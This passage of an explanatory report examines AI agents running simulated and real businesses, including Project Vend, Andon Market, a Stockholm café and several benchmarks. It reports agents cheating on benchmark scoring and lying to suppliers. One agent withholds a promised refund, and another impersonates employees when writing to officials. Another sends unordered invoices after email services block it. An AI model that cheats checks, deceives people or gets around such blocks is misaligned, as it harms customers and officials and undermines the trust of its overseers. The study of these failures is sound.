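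Experimenters can make cheating harder by keeping the scoring code out of the agent's reach. In Learn2Play Bench, agents send commands and receive text, with no access to the game's source code or to the programs that calculate the best score. Where that isn't possible, experimenters can read the traces and publish the result under each way of counting runs with cheating, as METR did. METR also suspects that its prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat, so a cheating rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

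This problem makes GPT-5.6 Sol's exact horizon unreliable. The broader finding that horizons have grown since 2025 still holds, because even the strictest count gives GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours, compared with 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's earlier set of tasks. In the simulated businesses, lying to a supplier isn't cheating in METR's sense unless the rules forbid it. The lying raises doubts about the agent's conduct, but the profit is real within the simulation.

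### Familiar rules and simulated people

A model may already know a game's rules, as with Pokémon. Prior knowledge can also help it run a simulated business, though less obviously. GPT-4o set the reference prices in the 2025 version of Vending-Bench. Other language models have learned from much of the same text, so they may guess similar prices without testing any.

An agent can score well without learning if its habits already suit the sandbox. For example, a drink that costs the agent $1.50 sells six cans a day at its reference price of $2.50, and each 1% change from that price moves sales by 1.5% in the opposite direction. The best price is about $2.83, which makes $6.40 a day. An agent that charges $2.75 out of habit makes $6.38, so it loses almost nothing by never testing other prices. If the experimenter secretly raises the reference price to $5, the best price becomes about $4.92 and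 makes $21 a day, while the habitual $2.75 makes only $12.56. The agents' balances then separate those that learned from those that relied on habit. The counterintuitive rules in Learn2Play also help separate learning from habit.

Simulated people can also make a result misleading. Petersson thinks it is practically impossible to fully reproduce how real customers behave. A supplier played by a language model may be too easy to persuade, or may give in to the same argument every time. An agent could then get good prices with one trick and look like a skilled negotiator. Experimenters could check for this by having a different model play the suppliers and seeing whether the agent still gets good prices.

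A simulation may also leave out the long-term consequences of bad behaviour. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and never sent it, after weighing the money against the risk of bad reviews. A Latent Space host remarked that the simulation had no penalty for the lie. Without one, keeping the money was the better choice for an agent scored on its balance, but the same policy could ruin a real shop that depends on regular customers.

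These objections apply least to results from games with invented rules, because the rules are unfamiliar and there are no simulated customers whose behaviour has to be realistic. Profits in simulated businesses are harder to generalise to real ones, and so are failures. Claude Opus 4.8 emptied its MerchantBench store on the assumption that customers would switch to the remaining products, which would often be true in a real shop. Ignoring months of sales figures was still a mistake.

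## Agents running real businesses

Since 2025, a few companies have given agents real money, suppliers and customers. No formula determines how these customers behave, so the results are a useful check on those from simulated businesses. But people step in when a real business goes wrong, so a change of strategy may come from them rather than the agent.

### Project Vend's first shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop at the agent's request and, without its knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned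 that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. According to Futurism, this phase lasted a month.

The shop lost money, although Anthropic reports that the agent changed its strategy in response to customers. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, the agent began selling "specialty metal items". When another employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a pre-order service called "Custom Concierge". But it quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost, and the largest drop in the shop's value came from selling them at a loss.

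The agent was much less responsive on prices. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When a customer pointed out that its $3 Coke Zero was next to a staff fridge with free Coke Zero, the agent changed nothing. When another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

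The agent's clearest failure to revise its strategy involved discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, and an employee objected that they made up about 99% of its customers. A discount that broad lowers the price for nearly everyone, and on an item that costs $2 and sells for $3, it would cut the profit from $1 to 25 cents. The agent agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

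The agent could understand the objection and state a better rule, but it didn't stick to the rule. It may have lost track of its announcement, or given more weight to each new customer's plea. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, and also says memory was a substantial problem. The published account doesn't separate the two causes, which would need different remedies.

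The agent also began to act as if it were human. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day, and its notes described a fictitious meeting in which Anthropic's security team said somebody had modified it to think it was human as a joke. After that it went back to work. This false explanation seems to have helped the agent recover, whereas false beliefs led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give up its business in Vending-Bench. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

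### Repairs by the operators

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the business did much better. The operators replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They also gave the agent a web browser, customer records, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost. New instructions required the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, which made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic.

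Anthropic counts these required checks among its most effective changes. People, not the agent, drew the lesson from the tungsten cubes and added the checks. The system as a whole improved, and the agent may have run it competently, but this is not evidence that the agent learned from its losses.

The operators also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash also made an arithmetic error in one message. The shop had earned $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 target, and Cash gave the shortfall as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

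Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A third agent, which designed merchandise, did better, perhaps because it had a separate job.

Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic can't say how much each change contributed, because changes to the model, tools, instructions and staff of agents overlapped. Employees, who were the customers, also grew tired of asking for discounts. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested versions from both phases in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine there went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. The profits at Anthropic may therefore have depended partly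 on customers who had stopped trying to exploit the agent.

People also kept individual mistakes from becoming serious. The agent had to ask a human before every purchase. Staff stopped it from signing a contract for future delivery of onions that would have broken a 1958 US law, and from offering a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a customer persuaded it that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, the operators had to retake control.

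Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes another case in which people helped an agent correct a mistake, this time with more money at stake. By August 2025 the company had seven vending machines at AI and technology firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. One agent launched a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. When a customer questioned whether this was viable, the agent worked out that it had promised about $493,345 worth of goods for $40, and asked Andon Labs what to do. The orders were then cancelled.

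The company also sent its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. It found that reminders about profit from staff or well-meaning customers helped keep agents on track. Still, no agent had made a meaningful profit by then.

### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Observer reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna hired contractors and staff, and it handles stock, prices, bookkeeping and shifts. The employees open the shop and serve customers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay regardless of the agent's decisions.

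The shop is supposed to make a profit but hasn't so far. In May, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after about five months. Revenue by then was about $20,000, or $4,000 a month, so either sales had fallen or Luna's estimate had been too high.

The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the balance. The shop took in $20,000, so it must have spent about $60,000 from the account. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and etailment puts the cost of the AI at another $20,000, which would leave $2,500 for five months of wages and stock. Andon Labs has therefore almost certainly paid some of the bills separately. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says the shop is down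 $62,000. That figure may include the AI costs, or the writer may have mistaken the money left for the money lost.

Press reports in August focused on Luna's decision to dismiss a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. The Telugu newspaper Sakshi reports in *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* that staff reminded Luna of the policy and asked it to review the worker's record. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people carried out.

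Luna had the evidence for weeks and had already written a rule for dealing with it, but acted only when somebody pointed out that the rule applied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also ignored its own rule in *YC-Bench*, but the shop had employees who could notice such lapses. One of them told the *Times* that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Luna also approved every time-off request, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and Andon Labs had to intervene several times over labour law.

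The model running Luna changed during the five months. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May and Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Backlund told Observer that the company will try new models as they come out. This makes the results hard to interpret, because each new model takes over a business that an earlier one has shaped. If sales rise after a change of model, the cause could be the new model, the season or the delayed effect of an earlier decision.

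Sales may also be a poor measure of the agent's skill, since some people visit because an AI runs the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote Andon Labs. The company learns from the shop but also benefits from the publicity, which is a good reason to want independent accounts of the shop's finances.

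### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Mona was told to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged permits and suppliers, hired the baristas and ordered stock, while the baristas made and served the coffee.

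Sweden's digital identity system, BankID, was an obstacle that no vending simulation had included. Mona couldn't use it, so people completed the steps that required it, such as registering the business. Elsewhere, Mona chose suppliers that didn't ask for it. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract to avoid BankID, without comparing prices. Mona adapted to the constraint, but took on a long commitment to avoid a problem that would have lasted only minutes.

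Mona's orders were erratic. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the problem to Mona forgetting old orders once they drop out of its context window. That could explain the repeat orders, but not why Mona ordered an ingredient the menu didn't use.

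Mona also wrote to officials under the names of Andon Labs employees. When warned, it promised to stop, but it soon used another colleague's name. Anyone who stopped reading the trace on the day of the promise would have thought the agent had successfully revised its behavior, as with the promise to abolish discounts at Anthropic.

By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of its budget of over $21,000 remained. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports a loss of $6,000 under Gemini, which presumably excludes much of the set-up.

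The change of model didn't make the café profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the revenue. In its first week, the café had taken about $1,068, or $153 a day. To match that with fewer than 10 purchases a day, the average purchase would have to be more than $15.

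This doesn't show that the GPT model was worse than Gemini. Curious visitors may have stopped coming, and the new model took over the café's existing location, contracts and reputation. To separate these explanations, Andon Labs would have needed a second café that Gemini continued to run.

### Three days to find a customer

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published by early December 2026, agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. The test covered 15 businesses, five run on models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all 15 lost money. The averages in the table are calculated from the individual results.

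| Model's developer | Sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Google | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

Other details are less certain. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries, gives a budget of $1,000 per business and a duration of 77 hours. It names two of the models as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also says that only Claude earned revenue, but Andon Labs' own list shows one sale by ClearLoad, a Google-run business.

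The ranking by profit is misleading because an agent that did nothing would have lost $0 and ranked first. According to SnipVote, the OpenAI model avoided advertising and made no sales. If SnipVote's figure of $698 for Claude's revenue is right, the five Claude businesses spent about $342 each, nearly four times as much as the OpenAI ones. The Claude businesses lost more but were the only group to find customers repeatedly. Half of Claude's losses came from one business that printed funeral programmes, so the gap between the two groups could also be due to luck.

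Simulated businesses mostly leave out the search for customers. In Vending-Bench 2, where the best agents make a profit, the simulation uses a formula to generate buyers from the start. But the real businesses had only about three days, and few human founders would make a profit in that time either. Three days is also too short to test whether an agent can stick with a strategy or recognize when to drop one.

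A similar test in August was even less successful. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers. Running the models cost about $2,800, more than the $2,100 the agents had between them. Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the test, one for over 40 hours in a row. Waiting can make sense after sending out offers, but in a three-day test it uses up much of the available time.

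One agent, Qwen 3.8, did revise its strategy, with bad results. It was emailing strangers to sell reviews of their code until the email services blocked it for sending too much. It then switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe would deliver those itself, and sent 50 for $12,350 of work nobody had ordered. It had treated the block as a delivery problem instead of a sign that people didn't want the emails. The experimenters halted the run and cancelled the invoices, then did the same with Grok 4.5, which had also begun sending invoices.

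### How a few rescues can change the result

Even rare human help can account for much of an agent's apparent reliability. In the earlier recovery model, an agent that couldn't repair 5% of its errors had a 37% chance of being on track after 2,000 steps. If a person steps in to make each of those errors repairable, the chance rises to 91%. This takes an average of about 0.9 interventions over the whole run. An owner could therefore accurately report that people hardly ever intervened, even if the business would probably have failed without them.

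The number of interventions is a poor measure of autonomy unless the operators also report what each one prevented. A person who restocks a fridge is doing physical work that the agent can't do, but one who cancels half a million dollars of orders, or reminds the agent that it wrote an attendance policy, replaces part of the judgement that the experiment is meant to test. None of these deployments has published a complete record of its interventions, so nobody can calculate how long the agents would have lasted without help.

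Running real businesses has exposed weaknesses that simulations didn't, such as giving in to friendly colleagues and ignoring labour law. It has also confirmed that agents outside a sandbox write rules and then fail to follow them. But each shop has run only once, and its model, tools and customers kept changing. Copying a real business into a simulation allows repeated runs, but everyone's replies then have to be simulated. With several vending machines, Andon Labs could also run a fair comparison in the real world by randomly choosing which ones get a new model or a weekly reminder about profit and leaving the others unchanged.
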